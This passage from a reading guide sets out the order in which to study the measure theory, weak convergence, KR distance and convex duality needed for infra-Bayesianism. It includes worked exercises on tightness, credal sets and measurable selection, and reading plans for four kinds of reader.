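Readers can test themselves on this stage with two exercises about a lever that releases seeds with probability p at each step, where the loss is 1 for a step without seeds. The first is to show that the expected total loss is 1−p for every discount factor γ. The monotone convergence theorem justifies exchanging the expectation with the infinite sum, because the terms are non-negative. The second is to write "seeds appear infinitely often" using countable unions and intersections of cylinders. This event is the intersection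 over n of the events "seeds appear at some step t ≥ n", and each event "seeds at step t" is a finite union of cylinders.

Weak convergence comes next because the later books use it constantly and Billingsley's three sections are the shortest route to Prokhorov's theorem. A reader who works only with finite action and observation sets could postpone these sections, since weak convergence is then equivalent to convergence of the probability of every finite history. But a reader who knows only that test may not recognise what fails when the observation set is infinite.

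For a stopping test, decide which of these families of distributions on the numbers 1, 2, 3, … are tight:

- all geometric distributions with mean at most 10;
- all geometric distributions;
- for each n ≥ 2, the distribution with probability 1 − 1/n on the number 1 and 1/n on the number n.

The family of all geometric distributions is not tight, because for any fixed K, the probability that the one with mean n yields a number no greater than K is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^K, which tends to 0 as n grows. The other two families are tight.

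The KR distance comes next because Villani's account of how it differs from weak convergence uses Prokhorov's theorem. The distributions in the last family are an example of the difference, since with the usual distance between numbers they converge weakly but not in KR distance. When the action and observation sets are finite, the KR distance can come before weak convergence, because the formula for histories needs only finite sums. A reader who plans to follow Gelb's proofs might prefer that order, since she defines closeness of distributions by the KR distance.

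A newcomer can test this stage by finding the KR distance between two distributions over histories and proving matching upper and lower bounds. In this exercise, the bird presses the same lever forever and γ = 0.9. Two environments release seeds with probability 0.5 at every step, except that in one of them the probability at step 10 is 0.6. The distance is 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.035. For the upper bound, the reader can use the same random number in both environments at each step, so the histories differ with probability 0.1 and first differ at step 10. For the lower bound, the reader can use the function that is 0.9¹⁰ on histories with seeds at step 10 and 0 on all others.

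The chapters of Aliprantis and Border come after weak convergence because a credal set is a compact set of measures in the weak topology. The duality sections depend less on weak convergence, and separation of convex sets requires no measure theory, so someone who knows convex optimisation could read Sections 5.9 to 5.14 at the start.

*Infra-Exercises, Part 1* also begins without measures, with concave functions of one real variable, and leads the reader to the theorem that matches infradistributions with their functionals. Jack Parker, Connall Garrod and Thomas Larsen added definitions and proof sketches to Appel's problems. One early result is a version of that theorem for a single outcome. Let h be a concave function on the real line that never decreases, never changes by more than x does, and has h(0) ≥ 0. Suppose the line c + mx is nowhere below h. Then:

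1. m ≥ 0, because a falling line would eventually pass below h(0), and h is at least h(0) for all positive x.
2. m ≤ 1, because h(−x) ≥ h(0) − x for positive x, and a steeper line would pass below that far enough to the left.
3. c ≥ h(0) ≥ 0.

When there is only one outcome, a reward function is a number x and a measure is a mass m, so each line is a pair (m, b) with b = c. The function h is the infimum of the lines above it, so it is the worst case over these pairs. The later problems replace x with a continuous function and the slope m with a measure.

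As a test of duality, suppose the outcome is seeds or no seeds, with non-negative rewards x and y, and let h = √(xy). Which pairs of a measure (m₁, m₂) and a number b satisfy m₁x + m₂y + b ≥ √(xy) for all x and y? The smallest value of m₁x + m₂y for a given product xy is 2√(m₁m₂xy), so these are the pairs with m₁m₂ ≥ 1/4 and b ≥ 0. The total mass m₁ + m₂ is at least 1, and it equals 1 only at (1/2, 1/2), so h is not the worst case over any credal set. For rewards of 1 and 4, the measure (1, 1/4) gives the correct value of 2, whereas (1/2, 1/2) gives 2.5.

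Kechris and Bogachev come last because a reader can do a lot without them. The choice between them depends on the problem, since Kechris is for measurable selection and Bogachev is for signed measures and conditional distributions. A reader with continuous observations has reason to open Bogachev much sooner, because they need the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem (Section 10.7) to define distributions over histories.

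A newcomer can test their understanding of measurable selection with the following problem. A sensor shows a number x, uniform between 0 and 1. In one environment the next press releases seeds with probability x, and in the other with probability 1 − x. The problem is to find the lowest overall probability of seeds, first when one environment must apply to all readings, and then when the environment can depend on the reading. The first answer is 1/2. The second is the average of min(x, 1 − x), which is 1/4. Using the first environment when x < 1/2 and the second otherwise achieves 1/4, and a full answer includes a check that this rule is measurable.

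### Four readers

The page counts below leave out the first stage, which most of these readers need unless they have taken courses in analysis and measure theory.

| Reader's aim | Read | Pages | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit papers of 2025–26 with finitely many outcomes | Finite-dimensional separation and minimax | None from the five books | Stages 2 to 5 |
| Gelb's sequence, parts one to four | Billingsley 1, 2, 5; Aliprantis and Border 3.16–3.17, 7.10–7.11 | 45 | Villani, Kechris, Bogachev |
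| Foundations of 2020–21 | Billingsley 1, 2, 5; the duality sections of Aliprantis and Border, with 3.16–3.17 and 17.11; Bogachev 8.1 and 8.6 | 96 | Villani, most of Kechris |
| Continuous observations | Billingsley 1, 2, 5; Villani; Aliprantis and Border 17.1–17.5; Srivastava; Bogachev 7.7, 10.4, 10.6–10.7 | 175 | Duality, if credal sets are enough |

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among the same options, and its choices don't change the state of the world. If it presses one of three levers at each of 100 steps and each press has two possible results, there are 6¹⁰⁰ possible records of presses and results. Because that number is finite, a reader studying problems like this doesn't need the theorems on weak convergence.

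This reader would do better to study learning theory. Kosoy's list recommends Parts II, III, V and VIII of *Bandit Algorithms* by Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári, and a 2023 paper by Foster, Golowich and Han on the decision-estimation coefficient. The coefficient is the value of a game in which the learner picks a distribution over decisions and an opponent picks the true model. The opponent wants the learner to have high regret while learning little. The infra-Bayesian version of this theory, from 2025, uses credal sets as models. The minimax theorem is therefore the most important background. If outcomes range over an interval instead of a finite set, the reader also needs Billingsley's sections.

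Someone following Gelb needs only the first stage for parts one and two, which cover the motivation and classical reinforcement learning. Part three introduces credal sets. Its proofs are in *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* and require the 45 pages in the table. Sections 17.1 to 17.5 of Aliprantis and Border are another 16 pages, needed only for the shorter proof that uses Berge's theorem. Villani can wait because two short arguments cover what these proofs use about the KR distance.

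Part four of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers decision processes whose transition probabilities are given by credal sets. With finitely many states, these sets lie in a finite-dimensional space, so no further topology is necessary. Part four shows that, with discounting and no time limit, some optimal policy uses the same rule at every step. The usual proof applies Banach's fixed-point theorem to the map that updates the agent's estimate of the worst-case loss from each state, since each update multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ. Kreyszig covers the theorem in Chapter 5, just after the chapters that Kosoy recommends. Part five goes beyond credal sets to treat problems such as Newcomb's, in which the environment can predict the agent's policy. The duality sections of Aliprantis and Border become useful there.

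A reader of the 2020–21 foundations should still start with Gelb's sequence, for the motivation and current terminology, and then do the infra-exercises before the older posts. Those posts have to be read in order. Kosoy and Appel call their later collection of results about infradistributions a grab-bag, but they require reading the first post on inframeasures before it. A reader should skip the collection's section on the topology of inframeasures, because a later post replaces it and reports that some of the old results were wrong or concerned the wrong topology. Villani is unnecessary, since Kosoy and Appel dropped the KR metric from their definitions. Kechris is useful only for the measurable selection in the proof about pullbacks, so a reader who stays with compact spaces can skip Kechris too.

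A reader who wants to extend results to continuous observations has the most to read and the fewest finished proofs to follow. After basic measure theory, this reader should study the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, then Billingsley, then Villani's Chapter 6, and leave measurable selection until a proof requires it. If the observations are counts, Miller's notes can replace Bogachev's construction of the measure, and selection is unnecessary. The reader will also need Aliprantis and Border's duality sections once the agent has to update on its observations.
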